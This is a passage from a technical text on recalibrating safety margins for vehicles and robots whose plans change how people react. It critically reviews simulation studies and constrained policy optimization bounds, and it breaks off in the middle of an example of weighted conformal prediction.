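A limit on the number of episodes is also useful, because each episode exposes people to risk. If the first radius is 1.25 metres above the fixed point and κ is 0.2, four shrinking steps bring it within 2 centimetres, apart from calibration error. Twenty more episodes of 1,000 runs would then gain almost nothing.

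When they stop, the engineers should keep the last plan they ran, if its measured radius is no larger than the radius it allowed for. Its safety guarantee then comes from its own trial runs. The next plan may have a slightly better objective value, but its safety depends on β_T being correct. The engineers can validly choose a plan after seeing the results if the values of δ cover all the episodes jointly, because the guarantee then holds for whichever episode they choose.

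A radius that alternately rises and falls is a warning sign. Small swings may be calibration error, which the engineers can check by adding runs. If the swings don't shrink, the planner may be jumping between routes. Suppose, as in the earlier crossing example, that a car cuts in front of a pedestrian when the radius is below 0.68 metres and passes behind her when it is larger. If cutting in front requires a radius of 1.2 metres and passing behind requires 0.4, no fixed point exists, and plain recalibration alternates between 0.4 and 1.2 forever.

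Smoothing can hide this problem. With a weight of 0.2, the radius in the example soon moves by only 6 to 11 centimetres per episode, which looks like ordinary noise, yet the car keeps switching between the two routes. The stopping rule therefore has to check the plan as well as the radius. The search method from the previous section avoids the problem by keeping the radius just above 0.68 metres.

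Meeting a stopping rule once does not prove that the process has settled. When Binny and Dixit continued one of their three-agent simulations past the stopping point, the margins began to oscillate again. The engineers can guard against a chance result by requiring the gap to stay small for two or three episodes in a row. If the measured radius rises while the plan stays almost the same, the cause is probably outside the planner, and the people or their surroundings may have changed. If so, the earlier runs no longer describe them, and the engineers have to return to a safe starting radius.

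## Judging the guarantee against the experiments

Researchers have tested these updates on simulated cars, drones and ground vehicles, and report two percentages that are easy to confuse. *Tube coverage* is the share of runs in which the other agent stays inside the tube, the region within a given radius of its forecast path. *Safety coverage* is the share of runs that are safe. Because the planner avoids the whole tube, safety coverage is at least as high as tube coverage and can be much higher.

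Suppose the radius is 0.54 metres, so the planner keeps the car 1.34 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. If she strays 0.7 metres directly away from the car, she leaves the tube, but the gap grows to 2.04 metres. If she strays 0.7 metres directly towards the car, the gap shrinks to 0.64 metres and the run is unsafe. Both runs lower the tube coverage, but only the second lowers the safety coverage.

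### Five update rules for a car and a pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared five ways of setting the radius in their car simulation, with 1,000 runs per episode and a target of 90%. Two correct for the pedestrian's reaction, one using the closed formula and the other using the search. A third uses plain recalibration, and the other two calibrate once and keep that radius.

With the correction, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and tube coverage stayed at or above the target in every episode. With plain recalibration, coverage fell below the target in the early episodes and recovered once the radius stopped changing. The one-off rules used a radius of 0.54 metres, and almost none of the pedestrian's paths stayed inside their tubes.

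A difference of 24 centimetres matters this much because the scores lie close together. The pedestrian reacts to a given plan the same way every time, and by the end of a run the random wobble has a standard deviation of only about 11 centimetres in each direction. A radius that is slightly too small therefore fails in nearly every run. The smaller radius also lets the car come closer to the pedestrian, which raises the scores further.

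The one-off rules were not necessarily dangerous. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues plot safety coverage for each rule but give no percentages for the one-off rules, and they object that these rules have no valid guarantee. A run would be unsafe only if the pedestrian were more than 0.54 metres from her forecast position, roughly in the direction of the car. The push always points away from the car, so this could happen only if the car first pushed her one way and then drove round to that side, or if the wobble was unusually large.

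The one-off rules also had lower costs, so a comparison of cost alone would favour the rules whose radius was wrong.

The correction also depends on κ, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report no value for it in the car study. The formula assumes that κ is below 1. In one version of the paper, they write that it was sometimes 1 or more in their experiments, so they estimated it and used it as a tunable parameter. They estimated the planner sensitivity by changing the current radius slightly in both directions and dividing the change in the plan by the change in the radius. They estimated the trajectory sensitivity in the same way, dividing the change in the pedestrian's path by the change in the plan.

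This gives the slope near the current plan, but the proof requires an upper limit that holds for every plan the planner might choose. A local slope also can't be used to predict a jump between routes.

The worst-case constants could not have produced these results. The β_T of 190 and L_U of 0.4 calculated earlier for this simulation give a κ of 76. With that κ and a starting radius of 2 metres, 20 updates with the closed formula would leave the radius at 1.54 metres or more, even if the pedestrian followed the forecast perfectly in every episode. The κ used for the published curves must have been much smaller. Because it was a tuned estimate, the evidence that those plans were safe comes almost entirely from the measured coverage rather than the theorem.

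The study also covers only one scene, in which the pedestrian always starts from the same point, the car always has the same goal, and the reaction follows one smooth formula. Within that scene, the comparison with plain recalibration supports the correction, because plain recalibration's tube coverage failed in the episodes where the theory predicts problems.

### Quadcopters that were safe under every rule

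In their quadcopter study, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 200 runs per episode. Under the corrected rule, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, the total reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68, and tube coverage stayed above 90%. The one-off rules kept the first measured radius, 1.31 metres, and received a lower total reward.

Every rule was safe in 100% of runs, including the rules without a correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters having trained together with the same policy and the same objective of avoiding collisions. They therefore fly as if their neighbours will be careful, and their behaviour hardly changes when the radius changes. With 200 safe runs out of 200, one can be 95% confident that the true safety rate is at least 98.5%. This is encouraging for these quadcopters, but it can't show which update rule is safer.

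The quadcopter also uses a feedback *safety filter* instead of an open-loop plan. This software adjusts each proposed action according to the current positions of the others, so it may avoid a neighbour that has left its tube. A fixed list of actions would not adjust, so the safety result provides little evidence about open-loop plans. The loop gain of 0.6 is also outside the convergence theorem's range.

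The measured radii suggest that the correction was barely needed. Trial runs with a radius of 8 metres gave a measured radius of 1.31 metres. When the radius in use settled at about 1 metre, the measured radius must also have been about 1 metre. The smaller radius thus seems to have made the neighbours slightly easier to predict, perhaps because the quadcopter flew straighter. The pedestrian, by contrast, becomes harder to predict as the car comes closer. If the required radius falls along with the radius in use, plain recalibration is safe, because a plan made with a radius of 1.31 metres needs a radius smaller than that.

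Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report that the corrected rule ended with a smaller radius than plain recalibration. This result is harder to explain. The correction affects only how the radius reaches a fixed point, so both rules have the same fixed points.

If κ is at most 0.6, there cannot be two different fixed points. If two were a metre apart, the required radius would have to differ by a metre between them, but a κ of 0.6 allows a difference of at most 60 centimetres. Plain recalibration would then reduce the distance to the single fixed point by at least 40% per episode. If that point is at 1 metre and the plain rule has reached 1.31 metres, the next two updates should bring it within about 19 and then 11 centimetres of the fixed point, apart from sampling error.

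There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- The plain rule may have stopped earlier. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues illustrate the corrected rule's flights in episodes 1 to 5 but the plain rule's only in episodes 1 and 2.
- With 200 runs, sampling error is large. At the confidence level of the car study, the ᾱ formula picks the third-highest of the 200 scores, which can vary considerably between batches.
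- The true sensitivity may exceed 0.6 in places, which would allow more than one fixed point.

The published results show that recalibrating can yield a higher reward than keeping the first radius, but they don't show which reason is right. The higher reward is weak evidence for the correction itself until someone runs both rules for equally long and repeats the comparison with new random seeds.

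### Two and three vehicles that avoid each other

Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that start on a circle and drive to goals roughly opposite their starting points. Each vehicle has a feedback controller and forecasts the others' movements with a neural network. With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle adds safety margins, and its forecasts are allowed to miss up to 15% of the time. With three, all vehicles add margins, and the permitted miss rate is 10%.

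The experiments compared driving without margins, calibrating once with 1,000 runs, and recalibrating over four rounds of 250 runs. Another version also retrained the forecasting network in every round. A run succeeds if the ego agent reaches its goal within 30 seconds without any collision. The two-vehicle figures come from 200 test runs per method.

| Vehicles | Method | Collisions | Forecasts missed | Success | Mean time to goal |
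|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margins | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 6.1 s |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| 2 | Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 6.7 s |
| 2 | Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 6.8 s |
| 3 | No margins | 35.2% | – | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
| 3 | Recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
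| 3 | Recalibrated and retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% | 11.9 s |

With two vehicles, recalibration raised the success rate without reducing collisions. The vehicle with one-off margins never collided. In all 19 of its failures it didn't reach the goal in time, sometimes because the two vehicles blocked each other. Recalibration cut the failures to seven, one of them a collision. It helped here by removing unnecessary caution. The collision counts of zero, one and three in 200 runs are too small to rank the methods that use margins.

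With three vehicles, one-off calibration instead made the margins too small, and forecasts missed four times as often as allowed. The direction of the error depends on how the other vehicles respond, so engineers can't assume that margins from an old policy will be cautious enough.

More data from the old policy did not help. After one-off calibration with 1,000 runs without margins, the miss rate was 0.3% with two vehicles and 40.4% with three. The first recalibration round used only 250 such runs, and the miss rates after it were almost the same, at 0.2% and 40.9%.

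The guarantee holds only at the end, and the results for each round show that earlier rounds can be too cautious or unsafe. With two vehicles, the first calibration eliminated collisions but made the margins far too wide. The second narrowed them, but 13 of 200 runs (6.5%) ended in a collision and the miss rate rose to 16.6%, above the permitted 15%. Two more rounds brought collisions down to 0.5%.

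The three-vehicle results give less support to recalibration on its own. Its final miss rate was 11.0%, slightly above the target, and its success rate was one percentage point lower than with one-off calibration. Two rounds earlier, the miss rate had been within the target, at 9.8%. Binny and Dixit describe this fixed point as unstable because of the renewed oscillation. All three vehicles also changed their margins at the same time, so each faced neighbours whose software had changed, a case that the per-episode theorem does not cover.

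Retraining made the largest difference with three vehicles, raising the success rate to 97% and eliminating collisions. But this improvement comes from better forecasts as well as new margins, so it can't be attributed entirely to recalibration. Binny and Dixit's figure of up to 9.6% more successes is a relative increase, from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points.

The miss rates are averages over forecasts from one to ten steps ahead, which can hide large differences between them. In the first round with retraining and three vehicles, the average miss rate was 71%, but it was 33% for forecasts one step ahead and 94% for those ten steps ahead. The permitted rate applies to each forecast distance separately, so the chance that at least one of the ten forecasts misses during a run may exceed it.

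### Formation flight with and without the correction

Cherenson and Panagou tested the correction directly by running the same update with and without it. Their teams of three ground vehicles and three drones kept a circular formation while steering around six obstacles. They updated the margins for errors in predicted acceleration ten times, and four teams ran 75 missions each per update, for 300 missions per update. A mission meets the requirement for drones if all three stay within their margin, and for ground vehicles if at least two do. The target for each type was 90% of missions.

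All the methods began with the same margins and faced the same random conditions:

- With the sensitivity term, the margins shrank and coverage stayed above 90% for both types.
- Without the term, coverage fell below the target after the first update, and fewer robots got through the mission without hitting an obstacle.
- Margins fixed after the first calibration did much worse, as did a controller with no margins.
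- A version with a central computer reached slightly smaller margins than the robots did by exchanging messages, because the robots use an upper bound on the calibrated value.

The drop without the correction term is the clearest sign in these experiments that omitting it can cause physical harm, because the drop appears in collisions as well as coverage. Cherenson and Panagou show it in graphs but don't print the percentages. The reactions here also come from teammates running the engineers' own software, and the obstacles don't move.

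Coverage above 90% doesn't confirm that the sensitivity coefficients of 9.4 and 10.3 are right, because coefficients that were much too large would also pass this test by keeping the margins close to their safe starting values. Good coverage is therefore weaker evidence for the correction when the margins change little. In the flight that Cherenson and Panagou illustrate, the drones use a margin of 1.33 metres per second squared, only 5% below the starting value of 1.40.

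Cherenson and Panagou also compared their method with a single-agent version, in which each robot updates its own margin from its own errors. The single-agent version comes from the paper on feedback controllers by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. For drones, it fell below the target after the fifth update. Cherenson and Panagou conclude that calibration has to account for the way robots affect one another.

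Arithmetic could explain part of this failure. The single-agent version targets 90% for each robot, but the drones meet their requirement only if all three stay within their margins. If each succeeded independently 90% of the time, all three would succeed in 0.9³ = 73% of missions. For the ground vehicles, at least two of three would succeed in 97%. This matches the reported pattern, in which the drones, not the ground vehicles, fall short. The real figures would differ because robots on the same mission are not independent and calibration targets slightly more than 90%. A fairer comparison would give each drone a stricter target, such as 96.7%, so that their permitted failures add up to 10%.

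Cherenson and Panagou ran the same comparison on teams of five ground vehicles and five drones tracking a moving target, where four of the five robots of each type had to meet their bound. Their method again kept coverage above the required 90% for both types. Without the sensitivity term, coverage did not consistently stay above 90%. The single-agent version fell below 90% only briefly, and only for the ground vehicles. The calculation for independent robots gives 92% coverage here, just above the requirement.

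Coverage needs a second measure, as the experiment with six drones sharing a payload shows. After five updates with 500 missions each, the margin had fallen from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons for the light-lift drones, but only to 1.48 for the heavy-lift drones. Coverage was 99.9% for the light-lift drones and 96.1% for the heavy-lift drones. A controller with zero margins had 0% coverage by definition, because any error exceeds a margin of zero. The position errors are more informative. With margins, the average of each drone's largest error fell from 10.5 to 7.7 centimetres, but the typical (root-mean-square) error rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 centimetres.

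### Tests outside a simulator

All of these results come from simulations, and Binny and Dixit name physical robots as future work. Experiments with real people nearby are possible, at least indoors. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plans its path together with people's responses, and reports tests in two simulators and in indoor experiments with a real robot. The planner influences how people move while satisfying explicit safety constraints. It relies on a model of how people avoid collisions, so the indoor experiments test that approach and can't confirm a radius carried over from an earlier plan.

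A first test of such a radius could be fairly small. Suppose 50 volunteers each cross once in front of a slow vehicle that has just switched to a revised plan. If the new radius covers 90% of people, the probability that ten or more volunteers leave the tube is about 2.5%. If it covers 75%, that probability is 84%. The experiment would detect a large error most of the time, but it could not distinguish 90% coverage from 88%. A failure like that of the one-off rules in the car study would be obvious after a handful of crossings.

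### A checklist for reading such a claim

- Does the percentage refer to safe runs or to runs inside the tube? High safety with low tube coverage may depend on people happening to move out of the way. Low tube coverage alone does not mean that anyone came too close.
- What counts as one trial? It may be a whole run, one robot's run or one forecast, and a rate averaged over many forecasts can look good even if most runs contain a miss.
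- Where does the sensitivity value come from? A derivation can give a bound if its assumptions hold. A slope measured near one plan is only an estimate, and a value tuned on a scene needs a test on other scenes.
- How far did the plan and the margin move? If they barely changed, almost any update rule would have kept its coverage.
- Did plain recalibration fail under the same conditions? If it did just as well, the experiment can't show that the correction was necessary.
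- Do the results cover every episode? A table that starts after convergence leaves out the rounds in which an invalid margin is most likely.
- Did the competing methods have the same requirement, the same amount of data and the same forecasts? A method that aims for 90% per robot will often miss a target of 90% for the whole team.
- How many updates did the test include? To support a confidence of 95% per update by testing alone, 59 independent updates would all have to produce a valid radius, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.
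- Does the policy use feedback? A controller that can swerve may stay safe with a radius that would be too small for an open-loop plan.
- Who reacted to the new plan? Simulated pedestrians who always step aside, robots trained to avoid collisions and real people can respond to the same revision in different ways.

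## Limiting policy updates in reinforcement learning

In an older approach from reinforcement learning, engineers restrict how much the new policy's choice of actions may differ from the old policy's. A theorem turns that restriction into a bound on the change in expected cost. Unlike every guarantee so far, this bound doesn't require a limit on how far other agents move when the plan changes.

The approach is for feedback policies that choose partly at random, giving every action a probability in each state, such as 90% for driving slowly and 10% for driving fast. Each step has a safety cost, for instance 1 if the car is too close to someone and 0 otherwise, and the constraint is usually that the expected total over a run must not exceed a limit d. With d = 1, a policy may spend ten steps too close to someone in one run out of ten, as long as it never gets too close in the other nine.

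### Comparing two policies one step at a time

Let V_t(s) be the expected cost from step t onwards if the old policy drives from state s. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost if the car first takes action a and the old policy drives after that. The *advantage* A_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) is the extra cost of that single action. (For a cost, a positive advantage is bad, despite the name.)

The difference between two policies over a run of T steps follows from a series of mixed runs:

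1. Let J_k be the expected cost when the new policy drives for the first k steps and the old policy for the rest. J_0 is then the cost of the old policy and J_T the cost of the new one.
2. J_k and J_(k−1) differ only in who chooses the action at step k. The new policy has driven up to that point in both cases, and the old policy drives afterwards. So J_k − J_(k−1) is the average of A_k(s_k, a_k) over runs of the new policy.
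3. Adding up all T differences gives

   J_new − J_old = Σ (from t = 1 to T) E_new[A_t(s_t, a_t)]

*e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proves this *policy-difference identity* for episodes of fixed length. The identity is exact, but the states on its right-hand side come from the new policy, which nobody has run yet. Engineers can estimate the sum using states that the old policy visited, but the estimate can be badly wrong.

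Suppose a delivery robot first picks a quiet or a busy aisle and then drives slowly or fast. In the quiet aisle, the chance of a near miss is 0% when driving slowly and 2% when driving fast. In the busy aisle, the chances are 10% and 50%. The old policy picks the busy aisle 10% of the time and always drives slowly, so 1% of its runs include a near miss. The new policy picks the busy aisle half the time and always drives fast, so 26% of its runs include one.

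Of this 25-percentage-point rise, the identity attributes 4 points to the choice of aisle and 21 to the speed. The estimate from old runs also attributes 4 points to the aisle, but only 5.8 to the speed, because the old policy rarely used the busy aisle. The estimated near-miss rate is therefore 10.8% of runs, and an engineer with a limit of 15% would approve the update.

### The bound in constrained policy optimization

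The error in this estimate depends on how far apart the policies are. *Total variation distance* measures this in a given state as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is 0 if the policies are identical in that state and 1 if they have no actions in common. In the robot example, it is 0.4 for the aisle and 1 for the speed.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used this distance to bound the error. Their method, CPO for short, treats runs as endless but counts a cost t steps ahead only γ^t times, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The bound is

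J_new ≤ J_old + E[A]/(1 − γ) + 2γε·E[D]/(1 − γ)²

Here D is the total variation distance, and E averages over states that the old policy visits. The new policy chooses the action in A. The number ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state.

CPO limits the policy change with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose average must not exceed δ. (In this section, δ is the allowed size of an update, not a confidence level.) By Pinsker's inequality, the average distance E[D] is then at most √(δ/2). If the planner keeps the first two terms of the bound within the limit d, the expected cost satisfies

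J_new ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001 ≈ 140

If each unsafe step counts as 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so a bound of d + 140 is useless. Reducing the 140 to 1 with the same ε would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. In practice ε also shrinks as the policies get closer, so a smaller reduction in δ might be enough. But ε is a maximum over all states, including those the old policy never reached, so trial runs can't establish its value.

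Achiam and colleagues concede that updates with a full guarantee would be too small to be practical. CPO therefore leaves the excess out of the constraint and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates how the reward and the cost would change with each of the policy's parameters.
2. It finds the change that raises the reward most while the estimated cost stays within d and the average KL divergence within δ. Researchers call the set of policies within δ the *trust region*.
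3. It checks the proposed policy against the recorded runs and shrinks the change if the estimates exceed the limits.
4. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, it makes a change that only reduces the cost.

In one simulated test of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In another, they collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the average constraint cost close to the limit. The published curves show only average costs, so readers can't tell from them how many individual runs were unsafe.

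Many other methods penalize the cost and adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. The weight lags behind changes in the policy, and Achiam and colleagues saw a four-legged robot's cost spike when it learned to run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning.

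*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reduces the lag by adding a correction whenever the cost is above its limit. The correction is larger when changing the policy's parameters has less effect on the cost. To remove an excess of 2, for example, the parameters have to move by 0.5 if each unit of change lowers the cost by 4, but by 4 if each unit lowers it by only 0.5. In simulated navigation and locomotion, this brought policies back to safety faster than competing methods. But the correction starts only after a policy has exceeded the limit, which may be too late when the trial runs involve people.

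### Limiting the worst moment of a run

A policy can have a low average total cost and still reach a dangerously high cost at a single step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the largest cost in a run. The policy-difference identity works only for sums, so the method rewrites the maximum as a sum. It stores the highest cost so far and adds only the increases above it. If the costs at five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.5.

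For a run of T steps, their bound is

J_new ≤ J_old + Σ E[A_t] + 2Tε·Σ E[D_t]

where J is now the expected largest cost, and both sums run over the T steps. Suppose the cost is the number of metres by which a car falls short of a required gap of 0.8 metres. Over 50 steps, if the policies never differ by more than 0.01 in any state, ε is at most 0.008 and the last term at most 2 × 50 × 0.008 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.4 metres. This is half the largest possible shortfall, even though the policy has hardly changed.

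In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering any of eight hazard zones. All the constrained methods had a cost limit of zero, but none met it. At the end of training, the average total cost per episode was 0.143 for the new method, 0.294 for CPO and 0.541 for a method without constraints. Over all of training, the average cost per step was 0.0020, 0.0041 and 0.0071, respectively. The robot's incursions were therefore less frequent or less severe with the new method, but these averages come from only two random seeds, and the hazards did not react to the robot.

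Zhao and colleagues stress that their guarantee is also for an average. If the largest shortfall in a run averages 1 centimetre, it can exceed 10 centimetres in at most 10% of runs, but it could be slightly above zero in every run. They recommend a separate safety monitor for critical uses. A follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), aims instead to keep the worst cost below the limit with high probability.

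### Episodes with a fixed end

The best action often depends on how much time is left, so Agnihotri and colleagues let the policy in e-COP differ from step to step. After each episode, e-COP updates the policy for the last step first and works backwards. It replaces CPO's trust region with a cap on how much a change in an action's probability can count in the update. It also adds a quadratic penalty that can take effect before the cost reaches its limit, so that the policy does not change abruptly at the limit.

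They tested e-COP on eight simulated tasks with 200 steps per episode and five training runs each. Its mean cost was within the limit on all eight. CPO exceeded the limit clearly on the two tasks in which a robot had to approach a goal:

| Task | Cost limit | e-COP cost | CPO cost | e-COP reward | CPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 25 | 24.5 ± 6.1 | 33.3 ± 10.7 | 81.5 | 89.2 |
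| Four-legged robot | 25 | 24.2 ± 8.4 | 35.1 ± 10.9 | 70.8 | 102.3 |

CPO earned more reward on these tasks by exceeding the limit. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and all four include 25, so five runs are too few to be sure which method meets the limit. Agnihotri and colleagues write that e-COP broke constraints only a few times during training, but they give no rate. They prove that, with large enough penalties, their modified problem has the same solutions as the original. The proof does not limit the cost of the policies tried during training.

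### Limiting the share of bad runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, come closer to the chance constraint used for the car. Their method, Canary, requires that the total cost of a run exceed a limit ℓ with a probability of at most α. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a mean μ and standard deviation σ, and requires

μ + σ·√(1/α − 1) ≤ ℓ

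For α = 0.02, the limit must be seven standard deviations above the mean. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

The experiments compared Canary with two versions of CPO. One gives each run a cost of 1 if the run exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. The other, CVaR-CPO, limits the average cost of the worst 2% of runs, much as the tomato planner limited its average shortfall. The figures are averages over 30 random seeds and the second half of training.

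| Task | Runs over the limit: Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Reward: Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with limited energy | 0.2% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 81 | 203 | 123 |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 1.1% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4.0 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 1.6% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Canary was the only method with an average below 2% on every task, and 82 of its 90 training runs were individually below 2%, but it earned a much lower reward. On the frozen lake, CVaR-CPO had about 2% of runs over the limit and earned almost 40% more than Canary.

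Tangri and Calliess extended CPO's worst-case bound to this constraint, but the bound can't explain the results. It contains the same factor 1/(1 − γ)², so it is infinite in the experiments, which did not discount costs (γ = 1). It also leaves out errors in estimating the mean and the variance. In the first two tasks, every training run ended with the Cantelli condition slightly violated. Most runs still met the 2% target because the condition is strict enough to cover much worse distributions than the real one.

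### A driving planner that stays close to a reference

Nie, Mei and colleagues published a lemma of this type for self-driving cars in *World Models as Adversaries* (July 2026). Their planner builds a route from a fixed vocabulary of short movements and gives each movement a probability. They train it against adversarial simulated road users, and keep it near a reference planner so that it can still drive in normal traffic. The lemma bounds how much this training can change the planner's expected *utility*, a score that combines progress and safety.

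Let D be the largest total variation distance between the two planners in any state, and suppose the utility of each step lies between −u and u. The proof compares two runs in the same scene:

1. As long as both planners have made the same movements, the other road users are in the same situation in both runs and react in the same way.
2. If the random draws match as closely as possible, the planners choose different movements at any given step with a probability of at most D.
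3. By step t, the runs have therefore separated with a probability of at most t·D.
4. Once they have separated, the utilities of a step can differ by at most 2u.
5. Adding up the steps gives a total difference of at most

   2u·D·(1 + 2 + … + T) = u·T(T + 1)·D

With discounting, the difference at step t counts γ^(t−1) times.

For T = 50, u = 1 and D = 0.001, the expected total utility, which can range from −50 to 50, changes by at most 2.55. Once D exceeds 0.039, the bound is larger than 100, the width of that range, and is therefore useless. A KL limit of 0.01 in every state, as in the CPO example, allows D to reach 0.071.

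The lemma's guarantee doesn't extend to the trained planner, because Nie and colleagues assume a strict limit in every state for the proof but only penalise the difference over whole trajectories during training. Utility also combines safety with progress, so collisions could increase without much change in the total if driving also became faster. To limit the change in collisions, engineers would have to apply the same argument to a cost that counts only collisions.

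Step 3 also bounds the probability of an unsafe run. A run can be unsafe under the new policy but safe under the old one only if the two versions diverge, so this probability rises by at most T·D.

### How the bounds grow with the length of a run

The bounds on total cost grow quickly with the length of a run because a small early difference can affect every later step. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that they scale with the square of the effective horizon, which is T for a run of fixed length and 1/(1 − γ) with discounting. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives separate bounds for runs of fixed length without discounting, where the original discounted formula becomes infinite.

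Much of this recent work concerns language models, where each action is a token (a small piece of text) and a run can last thousands of steps. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered a response of 4,096 tokens with a reward between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound on the error in the estimated improvement is then 1,677. They derived sharper bounds that grow with T^1.5 or T, where T is the number of steps. The best of these gives 8.2 if the total divergence over the response is only 0.01, which is about 200 times smaller than the classical bound but still about eight times the largest possible reward. For a run of 50 steps with the same per-step limit, the classical bound is 0.245 and the T^1.5 bound is about 0.05, so both could be useful.

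The sharper bounds still depend on the largest divergence at any step, which a limit on the average doesn't control. If the new policy behaves completely differently in a situation that arises once in 10,000 runs, the average hardly changes, but the maximum may be large. Li and colleagues therefore exclude a whole response from training if the divergence at any token exceeds a limit.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits on policy changes at the start of a response and relaxes them later, because early changes can affect more of the response. It also limits the accumulated change, so that many small deviations can't add up to a large one.

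The KL divergence gives a bound on the increase in the probability of an unsafe run, and this bound grows more slowly with run length than T·D. If the divergence is at most k per step, it is at most T·k over T steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability then rises by at most √(T·k/2), which doubles when the run is four times as long.

### Policy distance or trajectory sensitivity

This last bound is useless for the open-loop planner in the example of the car and the pedestrian, because the planner's two action lists have a distance of 1 at every step where they differ, even if the speeds are 1.00 and 1.01 metres per second. To use the bound, the engineers would have to add random noise to the commands, say with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. A change of Δ in the intended speed would then produce a KL divergence of Δ²/(2 × 0.1²) per step.

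Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs with the old noisy plan were unsafe. The engineers can be 95% confident that the plan's true failure rate is at most about 7.4%, which is 2.6 percentage points below 10%. Keeping √(50·k/2) below 0.026 requires k to be at most 0.000027, so each command can change by only 0.7 millimetres per second. With five times as much noise, each command could change five times as much, but the car would constantly jerk.

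The engineers can make larger policy updates if the car keeps its distance, because the trajectory sensitivity β_T is then much lower. At 3 metres or more, β_T is 1.6, so they can change every command by 0.1 metres per second if they add 16 centimetres to the radius. At 0.8 metres, the worst-case β_T is 190, and the same change would require an extra 19 metres.

| | Trajectory sensitivity | Distance between policies |
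|---|---|---|
| What engineers must know | How strongly people react to a change in the car's actions | How much the action probabilities change, and for a bound on cost also the largest cost or advantage |
| What the bound covers | The path in each run, and after calibration the probability of a safe run | Usually the average cost, or the probability of an unsafe run if the cost is 1 for such a run and 0 otherwise |
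| Growth with the number of steps T | Exponential in the worst case, but levels off if old differences fade | Typically T² for total cost, and T or √T for the probability of an unsafe run |
| A fixed list of actions | Works directly | Needs added randomness |
| Reactions that jump | No finite bound | Still valid |

The last row is the main reason to consider policy distance despite the tiny updates. When a pedestrian's choice between waiting and walking on rules out a finite β_T, the argument based on matching runs still works because it already allows for the worst case after the first different action.

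Both approaches assume that people respond to what the car does, not to which policy it is running. Some of Soni and Fox's walkers did not fit this assumption. If a company announces that its cars have become more assertive, pedestrians may behave differently before a car has done anything new, and neither bound covers that change.

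## Choosing another method when no usable sensitivity bound exists

Engineers need another way to revise a plan when people's reactions change abruptly, or when the worst-case trajectory sensitivity β_T is so large that the radius can hardly shrink. The easiest alternatives reuse the old trial runs, but they work only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one will do. If the new plan is unlike anything in the old runs, engineers have to state in advance how much people's behaviour could change, generate data that resemble the new situation, or let the car respond during the run.

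### Reweighting the old trial runs

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended split conformal prediction to cases where future runs come from a different distribution than the trial runs. Applied to a change of policy, the method gives each trial run a weight:

w = (probability of the run's actions under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

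The engineer also calculates the weight of the upcoming run and sets its score to infinity, because its real score is still unknown. The radius is the smallest value r for which the runs with scores up to r have at least 1 − α of the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal radius.

For example, a car chooses at random between passing a pedestrian at a distance and passing close to her. The old policy passes close in 20% of runs and the new policy in 60%, so each close pass under the old policy has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each distant pass a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The engineers have 40 trial runs of the old policy. In the 32 distant passes, the pedestrian stayed within 0.5 metres of the forecast. The eight close passes gave scores of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.75, 0.81, 0.88, 0.94 and 1.10 metres.

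- Without weights and with α = 0.1, the radius is the 37th smallest score, 0.81 metres. It covers the distant passes but on average only 5/9 of new close passes, so coverage under the new policy is about 73%.
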